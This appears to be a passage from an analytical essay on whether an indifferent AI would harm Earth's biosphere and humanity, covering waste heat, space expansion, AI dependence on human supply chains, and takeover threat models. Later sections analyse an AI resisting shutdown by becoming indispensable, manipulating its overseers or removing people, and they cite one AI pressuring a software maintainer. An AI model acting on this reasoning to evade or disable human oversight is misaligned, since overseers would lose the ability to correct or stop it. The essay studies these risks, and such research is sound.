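Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. In deep space, at 2.7 kelvins, it is about 110 times lower, so a computer operating at the limit could erase about 110 times as many bits with the same energy. Refrigerating the computer on Earth wouldn't help, because the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

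In 2017, Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong proposed the aestivation hypothesis as a possible reason why nobody has seen any aliens. The universe cools as it expands, so a civilization that saved its energy for the very distant future might do up to $10^{30}$ times as much computing with it. The hypothesis is named after the way some animals aestivate, or sleep through the hot season. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that waiting brings no such gain at present, because a computer can pass its disorder to other matter that is still orderly instead of heating empty space, and waiting doesn't reduce the energy this takes.

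The energy saved by computing in the cold gives few AIs a reason to leave the warm Earth to its present inhabitants. Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase a bit, which falls with temperature. Better design would therefore save much more energy than colder surroundings. An AI that runs on sunlight would also lose by moving outward. At ten times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a panel receives a hundredth of the light, while a surface warmed by that light has about a third of the absolute temperature. Even at Landauer's limit, each panel would support only about a thirtieth as much computing.

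A patient AI that brings its own fuel does better in cold places, but it also has the most reason to collect fuel before it leaves and to stop others from burning it in the meantime. An impatient AI has less interest in distant places and more in whatever is close by, which at first means the Earth.

### Whether space would spare the Earth

Soares replies that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. This is plausible for forests, since people already run power stations on wood, but it fails for much other life. About 15% of the world's biomass is deep underground, mostly microbes in aquifers and beneath the sea floor, and digging them up would probably take more energy than they contain. Ocean life holds only an hour's worth of sunlight per square metre, so filtering it out of the water doesn't seem worth the energy either. Even with forests, an AI that was short of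 machines would gain far more by using its machines to build solar farms than to gather wood.

Another reply is that expansion has to start where the factories already are. An AI would need chips, rockets and robots from Earth to build a chip factory on the Moon. Shams mentions that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. The IEA describes shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections, which an expanding AI would first have to relieve on Earth.

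This seems the stronger reply, because it applies even to an AI that would rather be in space. How much life would suffer depends on how long the early stage lasts, so a cheap route to space gives living things some protection, but only if it opens early enough. If the AI moved its further growth off the Earth after ten doublings, its solar farms could all be in deserts, though its mines and factories might not be. If it moved after 15, little land would be left to spare.

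The last reply is that an AI that went into space for energy could still end life on Earth by taking the sunlight, as with Soares's Dyson sphere. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions another method in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*. An AI could pull hydrogen out of the Sun and fuse it in reactors that capture almost all of the energy. Ordinary sunshine would then waste fuel that the AI could use.

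Even a partial shell of collectors could do serious harm. The temperature at which a planet radiates heat to space varies with the fourth root of the sunlight it absorbs. Kleidon gives this temperature as 255 kelvins for the Earth. If collectors blocked 1% of the Earth's sunlight, this temperature would fall by about 0.6 degrees. Blocking 10% would lower it by nearly 7 degrees, about the difference between the present climate and the last ice age, and blocking half would lower it by about 40. These figures ignore the extra cooling from spreading ice.

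The collectors would dim the Earth only if they passed between it and the Sun, and an AI that cared could keep them out of the way. An indifferent AI wouldn't bother unless the dimming affected its own work. Collecting even 1% of the Sun's output would take 46 doublings of the power used by data centres in 2025, compared with 15 for covering the land. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industry, which could wreck the Earth's climate, are more plausible and much more important than a Dyson sphere. They would also come first, while most of the AI's factories were still on the ground.

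## Heat, pollution and the conditions that life and machines need

Heat is the one by-product of industry that an AI could not avoid. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into waste heat, and motors and furnaces eventually do the same. An AI could filter its smoke and clean its waste water, but all the energy it got from a gas field or a reactor would eventually warm the air, the ground or the sea. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space.

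### How waste heat warms a planet

A warm body radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

$$F = \sigma T^4$$

Here $F$ is the power radiated from each square metre, $T$ is the temperature in kelvins and $\sigma$ is a constant, about $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$. Averaged over its whole surface, the Earth (with its atmosphere) absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates nearly the same amount. If industry adds a fraction $x$ to this heat, the planet warms until it radiates that much more. Its temperature then rises by a factor of $(1+x)^{1/4}$. When $x$ is small, this is close to $1 + x/4$, so

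$$\frac{\Delta T}{T} \approx \frac{x}{4}$$

Waste heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight would raise the Earth's temperature by about a quarter of 1%. That is 0.64 degrees if we start from the 255 kelvins at which the Earth radiates to space, or 0.72 degrees if we start from the average surface temperature of 288 kelvins.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use the exact form of this rule to ask how long a planet could stay habitable if its inhabitants kept using more energy. They expect the rule to underestimate the warming because it leaves out the atmospheric changes that would follow. They compare it with an earlier climate simulation for the United States and western Europe, which gave 0.44 to 0.54 degrees of warming for waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre. The rule gives 0.36 degrees, the low end of their own range.

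Waste heat currently has little effect on the global climate. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. So an AI powered by natural gas today would warm the planet mainly through its carbon dioxide emissions. Waste heat is a concern for later, even if all the power comes from carbon-free nuclear reactors.

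### How soon the heat would matter

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Energy use would have to double six times to reach 1% of that. The table shows how long this and some larger changes would take if energy use grew by 2% or 15% a year. Balbi and Lingam give 2% as the average growth rate of energy use in the industrial era, and 15% is the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use. The table's thresholds for harmful effects come from earlier research cited by Balbi and Lingam.

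| Warming at the surface | Possible effect | Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings of today's energy use | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 degrees | Similar in size to part of the warming so far | 1% | 6 | 208 | 29 |
| 6 degrees | Global collapse of biodiversity | 9% | 9 | 316 | 45 |
| 12 degrees | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 18% | 10 | 353 | 50 |
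| 42 degrees | The planet starts to lose its water | 72% | 12 | 424 | 60 |

The growth rate matters far more than the exact threshold. Warming would rise from 0.7 degrees to 6 degrees after only three doublings of the world's energy use, which would take three years if an industrial expansion run by AI systems doubled it every year.

Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth in energy use of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth, which they place around 1800 for humans. Starting from today's 20 terawatts, growth of 1% a year would cause 6 degrees of warming after about 630 years. They see three possible outcomes for a technological species: it dies out, it stops increasing its energy use, or it moves some of its industry into space.

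Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth to the boiling point of water, which they call the Kelvin limit. At 15% growth, they get 67 years. Their figure implies a starting temperature of 255 kelvins, although the surface is at 288. Starting from 288 brings the date forward by only four or five years.

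A more serious problem is that the 67-year figure applies the growth rate of AI's electricity use to all human energy use, including cars and steelworks. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves say that AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If we put the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2025 into their formula and ignore the rest of the economy, the answer is 106 years. Both figures also assume that 15% growth continues for generations, and they list several things that could slow it, such as high energy prices and more efficient hardware.

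Their comparison of heat with fuel is more useful. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to supply over 20 million times the energy in all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. If energy use grew by 15% a year, this would last about 147 years. At any of the growth rates they consider, the planet would boil in roughly half the time needed to use up the deuterium. Heat would therefore force an AI with working fusion reactors to stop growing on Earth long before it ran out of fuel.

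Solar panels run on sunlight that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway, but they add some heat because they are usually darker than the ground they cover. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, are therefore nearly right to call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe. Suppose a pale desert reflects 35% of the sunlight that reaches it, and a panel reflects 5% and turns 20% into electricity. For every 100 joules of sunlight, the panel absorbs 30 joules more than the sand did and delivers 20 joules of electricity. It therefore adds 1.5 joules of heat to the planet for each joule of electricity, compared with about 3 joules for a nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity.

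A forest might reflect only 15% of sunlight, in which case the same panel would add half a joule of heat per joule of electricity. So an AI that built its solar farms in deserts to spare the forests would warm the planet somewhat more. The difference would be small until the farms covered a large part of the land. Balbi and Lingam also warn that solar panels affect local climates in complicated ways and can cool them.

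### The claim of a 6.5-year limit

A second paper by the same pair, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, contains a much more alarming number. It says that the heat people cause to build up will cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. The calculation is simple. Zhu and Zhu take the Earth to be 0.3 degrees short of 1.5 degrees of warming, and estimate that each degree takes $4.76 \times 10^{23}$ joules. The Earth currently absorbs $2.19 \times 10^{22}$ joules more each year than it radiates, which gives

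$$\frac{0.3 \times 4.76 \times 10^{23}}{2.19 \times 10^{22}} \approx 6.5 \text{ years}$$

Zhu and Zhu made this estimate for a world in which AI has no further effect. They acknowledge that the yearly surplus exists mostly because greenhouse gases trap heat, and they call AI's waste heat a minor factor at present.

| Source of heat | Joules per year | Time to supply 0.3 degrees of warming alone |
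|---|---|---|
| The Earth's whole surplus | $2.19 \times 10^{22}$ | 6.5 years |
| All human energy use | $6.3 \times 10^{20}$ | about 220 years |
| Data centres in 2025 | $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ | about 80,000 years |

Even the last two times are too short, because the Earth would radiate much of the heat away as it warmed.

Zhu and Zhu also say that uncontrolled growth in computing could use up the margin in four to five years. To shorten the time from 6.5 years to five through waste heat alone, AI systems would have to release an average of about 200 terawatts over the next five years, ten times the power people use for all purposes. Zhu and Zhu also treat 1.5 degrees as the point at which the global ecosystem collapses irreversibly, but they calculate only when the Earth would reach that temperature.

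AI could still affect how soon the Earth reaches 1.5 degrees of warming, through the fuel it burns or saves. For example, Zhu and Zhu say that planning better routes for the world's 40,000 large cargo ships would take very little computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They add that people tend to use such savings to do more, which is called the Jevons paradox. An AI whose goal was to do as much computing as possible would likewise use the savings to compute more.

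An AI's data centres could warm their surroundings, affecting the people and animals that live nearby, before they changed the global climate. Fortune (2026) describes a study, not yet peer reviewed, that found heat islands around data centres. The researchers calculated that people could feel the effect up to 6.2 miles away and that it could reach as many as 343 million people. Some of this warming may come from replacing plants with roofs and tarmac.

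### What hardware tolerates

An indifferent AI would limit its heat only if the heat caused it problems. Suppose a data centre's cooling water is at 45°C and the outside air is at 25°C. If the climate warmed by 6 degrees, the difference would shrink from 20 degrees to 14, and the data centre would need about 40% more cooling surface to lose the same amount of heat. That expense would be manageable, but the same warming might destroy most of the world's ecosystems. Over a fairly wide range of temperatures, then, an AI could find it cheaper to install larger coolers than to limit its industry.

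Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI safety, and Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, think that something worse would happen. Their argument, called substrate-needs convergence, is about a self-sufficient AI, meaning one with enough robots, factories, mines and power to maintain and expand itself without human labour. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The AI consists of many parts, both hardware and software. The parts wear out, so the AI has to keep making new ones.
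2. The parts vary, because the AI learns new code and its factories never make two components exactly alike.
3. Every part affects its surroundings in countless small ways. Some of these effects happen to help that kind of part last longer or get copied more often.
4. Parts with such effects become more common, whether or not anyone planned it.
5. Hardware needs different conditions from living things. Over time, the surroundings come to suit the hardware, and living things die.

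Instrumental convergence is about what an agent would choose as a means to its goals, whereas Ellen and Landry's argument is about natural selection among the machines, and would apply even to an AI that cared about living things. They claim that the weight $W$ in the rule $G > C + W$ would not last, because machines that didn't spend resources on protecting life would outcompete those that did.

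For example, suppose half of an AI's chip factories catch their waste solvents and half pour them into rivers, where they harm fish but not machines. Catching the solvents takes some effort, so the polluting factories build new factories slightly faster, and the ratio of polluting to clean factories rises by 2% a year. After 100 years, there are about seven polluting factories for each clean one, and after 500 years, about 20,000. Landry estimates that selection of this kind would destroy the Earth's ecosystems in less than 500 years.

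In the same example, clean factories would gain ground instead if inspectors closed more than about 2% of the polluting factories each year. Ellen replies that any system of correction removes only the harmful effects it can detect, so the rest would spread. He thinks an AI could never predict or measure all the ways its parts affect the world. He compares the built-in safeguards to a faulty immune system that attacks healthy gut bacteria, and argues that selection would eventually remove the safeguards because they hold the machines back.

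One objection from critics is that selection needs variation, and engineers can make copying errors as rare as they like. If a machine stores three copies of each bit and goes by the majority, an error rate of one in a million falls to about three in a trillion. Ellen doubts that this works for a whole system. Error-correcting codes like this protect stored data, but they can't keep an AI the same if it is also supposed to learn, and they don't control how a factory affects a river.

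Another objection is that a single AI has no rivals, so nothing would drive the selection. Defenders of the argument answer that the AI's parts could still compete with each other, as cancer cells do within a body. But bodies suppress most cancers, and a capable AI might be much better at suppressing harmful competition among its parts, since it could inspect and redesign them.

Critics also point out that machines could leave the Earth. Ellen answers that a population of machines doesn't make decisions as a whole, any more than an invasive species in Australia can decide to move to another island, so some machines would stay and multiply. This answer assumes that no central authority controls the machines, which is disputed.

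The fifth step also seems weaker than Ellen and Landry suggest. Chip-making involves high temperatures and poisonous chemicals, but only inside the equipment. People melt iron at over 1,500°C without needing the surrounding countryside to be hot. Machines would benefit somewhat from a drier climate with less oxygen, since water and oxygen corrode metal, but sealing a building or painting a bridge would usually take far fewer resources than changing the atmosphere. Hardware tolerates many conditions that would kill living things, which removes one reason for an AI to avoid creating them, but hardware wouldn't necessarily work better in those conditions.

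Ellen and Landry describe a real pressure that an AI's good intentions might not remove. Their conclusion that extinction is inevitable also assumes that no AI could ever keep this pressure in check, which they support mostly with general arguments about the limits of control. The speed of the process is uncertain too. If the polluting factories in the example gained only 0.02% a year, they would take 100 times as long to take over.

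### Whether machines would need life to stay cool

James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to that hypothesis, living things and their surroundings act together to keep the Earth fit for life, partly by controlling its temperature. In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicted that electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, would become the dominant form of life. They would think far faster than people, but they would still live on a planet that could overheat. He argued that they would want to preserve organic life because they would need it to keep the planet cool. He thought they would keep humans too, perhaps as pets.

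By this argument, even an indifferent AI has a reason to protect living things. Plants and plankton take carbon dioxide out of the air, and killing them would put much of it back. Burning everything that grows on land would release about 470 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly half as much as the air already holds. The resulting warming would make it harder for an AI to cool its chips, and that loss belongs in the cost term $C$.

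The argument gives an AI a less clear reason to protect humans. Forests and plankton cool the planet, while people warm it by burning fuel and cutting down trees. An AI that valued life only as a cooling system would have a reason to keep the Amazon rainforest but no similar reason to keep São Paulo. It might see people as a source of unwanted heat.

The time scale is another difficulty. One threat Lovelock had in mind is the Sun, which brightens by roughly 1% every 100 million years. Six doublings of human energy use would have about the same effect on the Earth's temperature. An AI with a growing industry would therefore have to deal with its own heat long before the Sun's. The biosphere can't do much about waste heat, because plants can remove carbon dioxide from the air but can't reduce the energy that a reactor releases.

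Machines might also cool the planet without help from living things. Balbi and Lingam mention several methods, including spraying fine particles into the atmosphere to reflect more sunlight, placing sunshades in space, and moving the Earth to a wider orbit. To cancel waste heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight, a sunshade would have to block about 1% of the light and cover at least 1.3 million square kilometres, about the size of Peru. This is far beyond anything people can build in space today, but the solar farms needed after ten doublings of data centres' electricity use would cover nearly four times that area on the ground.

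Cooling the Earth with a sunshade would suit machines better than plants. To cancel 6 degrees of warming from waste heat, the shade would have to block nearly 9% of the sunlight. The average temperature would stay the same, but every plant on Earth would get that much less light. Solar farms would lose the same share, so an AI that relied on them would have some reason to use less shade, unlike one that ran on fusion.

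An AI would give up less to keep living things for their cooling if it had substitutes. If a sunshade could cool the planet with less land and effort than the world's forests, the AI could do without the forests. Lovelock's reason is therefore strongest early on, when an AI depends on a stable climate and has no other way to maintain it. Destroying a system that the AI didn't fully understand and couldn't rebuild would also be risky during that time. Forests also have the advantage of maintaining themselves, while a sunshade or a layer of particles needs constant upkeep.

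Lovelock's cyborgs and Ellen and Landry's machines affect the living world differently, largely because they tolerate different amounts of heat. If machines fail at temperatures only slightly above those that kill living things, an AI that protects itself will also protect much of the living world. If they can run on a planet that is 20 or 30 degrees warmer, protecting itself gives the AI little reason to keep the planet cool enough for life. Better hardware would probably tolerate a wider range of temperatures, which might weaken an AI's need for a cool planet.

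### Extinction that nobody intends

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways AI could lead to omnicide, the death of all or almost all humans. They first separate intentional from unintentional omnicide, then divide the intentional cases by whether a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intended to kill.

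Their example of the unintentional kind begins with language models handling business letters. Robots then become common, gain legal rights, and take over nearly all paid work and most political offices. They also become industry's main customers. In one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels. Pollution that poisons people but doesn't affect machines also increases. Within a few years of the world giving up farming, most of the remaining humans starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

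If electricity sells for three cents a kilowatt-hour, a hectare of solar farm producing 11 watts per square metre would earn about $29,000 a year. A hectare yielding eight tonnes of wheat at $200 a tonne would earn $1,600. The solar farm costs far more to build, which helps protect the wheat field today, but so does demand for food. If farmers gave up too many fields, food would become scarce and hungry people would pay more for it, making wheat worth growing again. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people have no income, so they can't bid the price up.

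In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots take over the workforce in 2030 and agriculture disappears soon afterwards. That timing is doubtful. Data centres could use a thousand times as much electricity as they do now, and the solar farms needed to power them would still fit in the Sahara. Builders might prefer farmland because it is usually flat and close to roads and power lines, but they would have to build extraordinarily fast to use most of it within a few years. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast, and the mechanism would work the same way if it took a century.

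The scenario also involves some intent, since the machines kill people who protest violently "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman say elsewhere that an omnicide counts as intentional if it results from an intent to kill even some people. They can still call this one unintentional because most of the victims die of hunger rather than in the fighting. But the machines know that people are starving, and they carry on. In the rule's terms, they value human lives too little to give up the extra income from the land. A law that reserved enough farmland to feed everyone could prevent the famine, but by then humans no longer have the votes to pass one.

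## Humans as workforce and as threat

In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the machines can let people starve because they no longer need them. Today's AI systems, however, couldn't run for long without people to mine, build and repair things for them. People can also switch an AI off, which other living things can't do. A general AI would therefore have more reason to take notice of humans than of any other species. It would have reason to keep people alive and well because it needed workers, but also to control or remove them because they might stop it.

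### From the mine to the data centre

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, lists the main steps in making and running AI chips in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Miners dig up very pure quartz, factories turn it into thin discs of silicon, and lithography machines etch circuits into the discs to make chips. Builders put up the data centres and power stations that the chips need. Globaia's interactive map, *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, traces the supply chain through 13 countries and more than 60 companies. It covers farms and chemical plants as well as mines and chip factories, and marks about 400 real sites.

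People work at every stage. Several of the examples below come from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee that Asterisk magazine published in 2026. Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots.

| Stage | Example | What people do there |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Quartz from Spruce Pine in North Carolina, cobalt from Kolwezi in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Someone at each mine does the jobs that its machines can't |
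| Building chip-making machines | ASML in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands | Engineers design, assemble and adjust them |
| Making chips | TSMC's factories in Taiwan | Specialists know which settings each machine needs, and some work nights to fix faults |
| Housing and powering chips | The data centre in Abilene, Texas | Crews build the site, run power plants and replace broken parts |
| Connecting data centres to users | Fibre-optic cables on land and on the sea floor | Technicians climb poles and move through crawl spaces to replace cable |

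An AI couldn't end its dependence on humans by taking over one factory. The International Monetary Fund (2025) reports that TSMC makes almost all of the specialised chips used to train leading models. A few Korean and American firms supply the fastest memory, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), but a memory maker can't do the work of TSMC or ASML. The Korean memory makers rely on imported machinery and chemicals, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that manufacturers can't quickly approve a new supplier or process. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the supply chain as a network of companies rather than a single line, and the network begins with hardware makers and the people who label training data.

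### If everyone disappeared

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that an AI which killed everyone would probably doom itself. It was replying to Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts points out that humans could lose such a conflict without the AI winning.

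An AI without human workers would soon have trouble getting electricity, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, last about 5 to 7 years. To replace them, the AI would need the whole supply chain and the skills of the people who work in it. Engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship without writing it down, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

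How quickly an AI would lose its chips depends on how old they are. Suppose every GPU lasts exactly six years and production stops today. If factories had made the same number every year, half of the chips would still work after three years. If production had doubled every year, most of the chips would be new, and about 89% would still work after three years and 51% after five. In either case, none would work after six years.

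An AI could make its chips last longer by running a tenth of them at a time and storing the rest. If stored chips didn't deteriorate and the AI could maintain a power supply, this would give it 60 years. That might suit an AI with a small task to finish, but the pi-calculating AI would immediately lose nine tenths of its output and could never expand. A commenter on the post complained that AI Impacts hadn't tried to solve these problems from the AI's side and so had missed some obvious partial remedies. The commenter accepted that an AI would need people for more than zero days and thought the interesting question was how many.

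AI Impacts argues that even a very capable AI would have to test its skills before it could be confident of running the supply chain by itself, and that people would notice an AI practising chip-making much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. An AI could also try to persuade or force the right people to work for it until it had learned their skills, but this would be difficult because it would need the cooperation of many specialists in different countries.

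The argument only works for an AI that cares about the long term. AI Impacts accepts this, but says that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources. It doesn't rule out an AI that destroys people and itself together, as some human murderers do.

An AI may not need to practice in secret, though, because companies already want AI to run factories and power plants and would pay for the tests themselves. Another suggestion in the comments was to ask how the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could help an AI keep running without humans. That person could approve a backup power plant or an order of repair robots for ordinary business reasons, and so could an AI in the same job.

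The forum post *The AI apocalypse myth* argues more broadly that AI systems and humans live in symbiosis, and that only a suicidal AI would exterminate people. Several readers replied that an AI might need people now but not later. One pointed out that Uber depended on drivers but still tried to develop driverless cars. The author eventually agreed that AI would one day manage without humans, as children outgrow their need for parents, but thought it would be more likely to explore space than to kill people.

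Yudkowsky and Soares think the period of dependence could be short. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that an AI could start with existing computers, machines and robots, and use each generation of equipment to make the next. The AI would still need people at the start, but fewer at each step. AI Impacts' argument against a sudden attack is good for an AI that plans ahead and still depends on human workers, but much weaker for one that is willing to wait.

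### When AI might stop needing people

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, starting with the chips, robots, factories and power plants it already had. At first the AI systems could make their software more efficient to fit more copies on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz and build new factories, and they might have to deal with heat and pollution from their own industry.

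Passing the test depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI might know how to maintain a power grid but fail the test because humans had never given it enough robots. Cotra expects that gap to be short, since AI companies and chip makers will want to automate their work as soon as they can.

She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen.

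Their disagreement is partly about robots. Lee thinks robots are nowhere near matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heal small injuries, while a prototype robot might need repairs after a few days. Cotra suspects that software holds back current humanoid robots more than their bodies do, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

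Even a good robot might spread slowly. Six years before the debate, Lee had watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them had grown a lot by 2026, but its robots were still far from common. Once there is a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

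Simple arithmetic gives a similar period. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their production every year, they would pass a total of 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th. If each robot lasted only a week, there wouldn't be 100 million working robots until the 20th year. The six-year delay is a smaller problem than having to build 5.2 billion robots a year to keep 100 million working. So Lee seems right that durability matters at least as much as the number of robots factories can make.

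Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that chip makers would profit from training AI on these workers' unwritten knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn from textbooks and experiments even if it did the work badly at first. Lee isn't sure the profits would be large, since most routine tasks in a chip factory are probably automated already and the remaining workers deal with unusual faults.

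Cotra also thinks an AI might skip humanoid robots and instead direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee expects such technology to take decades to develop. The possibility of such machines is one reason her estimate is so much shorter than his, and there is little evidence about it either way.

### How many people an AI would need

An AI could still need some human workers long after it stopped needing most people. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and hire people to do what remains. In theory, he says, an AI could run a society by instructing workers who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra asked whether a thousand workers might be enough, but Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because each mine, pole and crawl space needs somebody nearby.

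Cotra guesses that today's AI population also depends on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to track this number, since an AI that needed only a few hundred workers might find enough who were willing or could be forced to help.

If 50 million people do the work an AI needs, they make up about 0.6% of humanity. If each of them relies on five others for food, medicine, teaching and so on, the total is 300 million, or less than 4%. The need for workers would therefore give the AI no direct reason to care what happened to the other 96%. But many of the workers would surely refuse to help an AI that harmed their friends and countries, which would give it an indirect reason.

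While it needs these people, an AI has good reason to treat them well. It can pay them, persuade them that its projects are worthwhile, and help protect them from epidemics and wars. An AI that wanted new chips would lose a great deal if a war closed Taiwan's chip factories, even if it didn't care about the people there. It would also have reason to look after the farmland, rivers and climate that keep its workers alive. In the rule $G > C + W$, any harm to workers or to the things they need adds to the cost $C$.

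An AI has less reason to protect its human workers as machines take over their jobs. An AI that expects to be self-sufficient in ten years might protect its workers today while spending part of its income on replacing them, much as Uber relied on drivers while funding self-driving cars. It could also slow the replacement once the remaining jobs were expensive to automate. If a technician costs $100,000 a year and a robot that does the same work costs $500,000, an AI that only wants more computing power would hire the technician.

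### The power to switch an AI off

People who can repair an AI's power supply can usually cut it off as well. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, calls this standing ability to stop or change an AI a veto, and argues that it is a cost to almost any goal. Suppose an AI would achieve $X^*$ if nobody ever intervened. If $v$ is the chance that people intervene and $L$ is what the AI would lose on average when they do, it can expect to achieve

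$$X^* - vL$$

A lower $v$ raises this total whether the AI wants digits of pi, paperclips or a restored wetland.

The conclusion holds only if the goal takes time, so that an interruption would matter, and can be achieved without humans being alive and well. The AI must also believe that intervention could never help it. An AI may want people to correct it if it isn't sure what its goal should be, or if it knows its goal but expects to make mistakes. Clark admits that the result is nearly true by definition once all the conditions are stated. He also says that it doesn't apply to agents designed to have incomplete preferences, such as those with preferences only between runs of the same length.

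Clark compares four things an AI could do about the veto: accept the risk, make itself indispensable, influence the people who might intervene, or remove their power to do so. Employees are in a similar position with their bosses, and companies with governments. They rarely overthrow those in charge, but they often make themselves hard to replace or lobby for rules they like.

An AI might become indispensable without planning to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that if hospitals, banks or transport networks come to rely on an AI, switching it off could do so much damage that nobody wants to, even if someone still can. Backup systems, and staff who still know how to work without AI, would make it easier to switch off. An AI that disliked being interrupted would therefore have a reason to argue against paying for these safeguards.

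The fourth response is the most dangerous for people, but a dependent AI would lose by it. If $S$ is what human labour and supplies add to the AI's results, an AI that successfully removes people gains $vL$ and loses $S$. Clark concludes that removal is worse than doing nothing whenever $S$ is larger than $vL$. A failed attempt would be even worse, because it is the action most likely to make people use the switch.

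Concern for people would not necessarily stop an AI from manipulating those who oversee it. Clark puts the staff of the leading AI companies and their regulators at roughly 20,000 people out of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 in every million. Suppose an AI wants to maximize total human welfare and expects its overseers to get in the way for reasons unrelated to welfare. On Clark's simplifying assumptions, even if manipulating all 20,000 destroyed everything good in their lives, it would reduce total welfare by only 2.5 millionths, so the AI would do it for any larger gain.

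This is a useful warning about adding up welfare, but the figure could easily change. If living under a machine that nobody can overrule makes everyone worse off, the AI has to count that loss for 8.1 billion people. It also has to count the mistakes its overseers would have caught. Clark accepts both points. On his argument, many AI systems have some reason to want less human oversight, but it remains open whether that reason is strong enough to act on. An agent may still act on a weak reason if doing so is easy, as when Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer to accept its code.

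### Removing people or watching them

An AI that had disabled every off switch could still face rivals, since people who built one general AI could build another with different goals. Soares argues that an indifferent AI would find it easier to take people apart for materials than to run a surveillance system that could catch every attempt to build a rival. The people being watched would look for ways around the system, and he asks why an AI would leave such clever opponents in place.

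Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied that an advanced AI society could guard people using very few resources. It could give every person several AI guards, which could also run the person's home and local services. He thinks the guards would use little energy compared with people's bodies, and far less than a trillionth of the society's resources.

The size of the AI's economy determines which of them is right. Suppose the guards for each person draw one kilowatt, about ten times the power a human body uses. Guarding 8.1 billion people would then take 8.1 terawatts.

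| The AI's power supply | Share needed for guarding everyone |
|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 | About 150 times the whole supply |
| Solar farms on all the world's land | About 0.5% |
| The Sun's whole output | About one part in 47 trillion |

An AI that had only today's data centres wouldn't have enough resources to guard everybody, but one that used most of the Sun's energy could do it with a tiny fraction of that energy. Soares's argument is therefore stronger for an AI at an early stage, though that is also when it most needs human workers.

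An AI might not have to watch everybody, because anyone building a rival would need advanced chips, which come from very few factories. It could save much effort by watching those factories and large data centres. Governments already use the chip supply chain to hold back competitors, as when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. According to the IMF, the restrictions may have pushed Chinese companies to find ways around them, which is the kind of problem Soares has in mind. An AI that controlled the factories itself would probably be better at stopping rivals than one that relied on export rules.

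Christiano agrees with Shulman about the resources needed. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using far less than a trillionth of its resources. He expects people to be in more danger from an AI that is too weak to do this. Such an AI might threaten people and carry out its threats to make them back down, or it might have no gentler way to protect itself.

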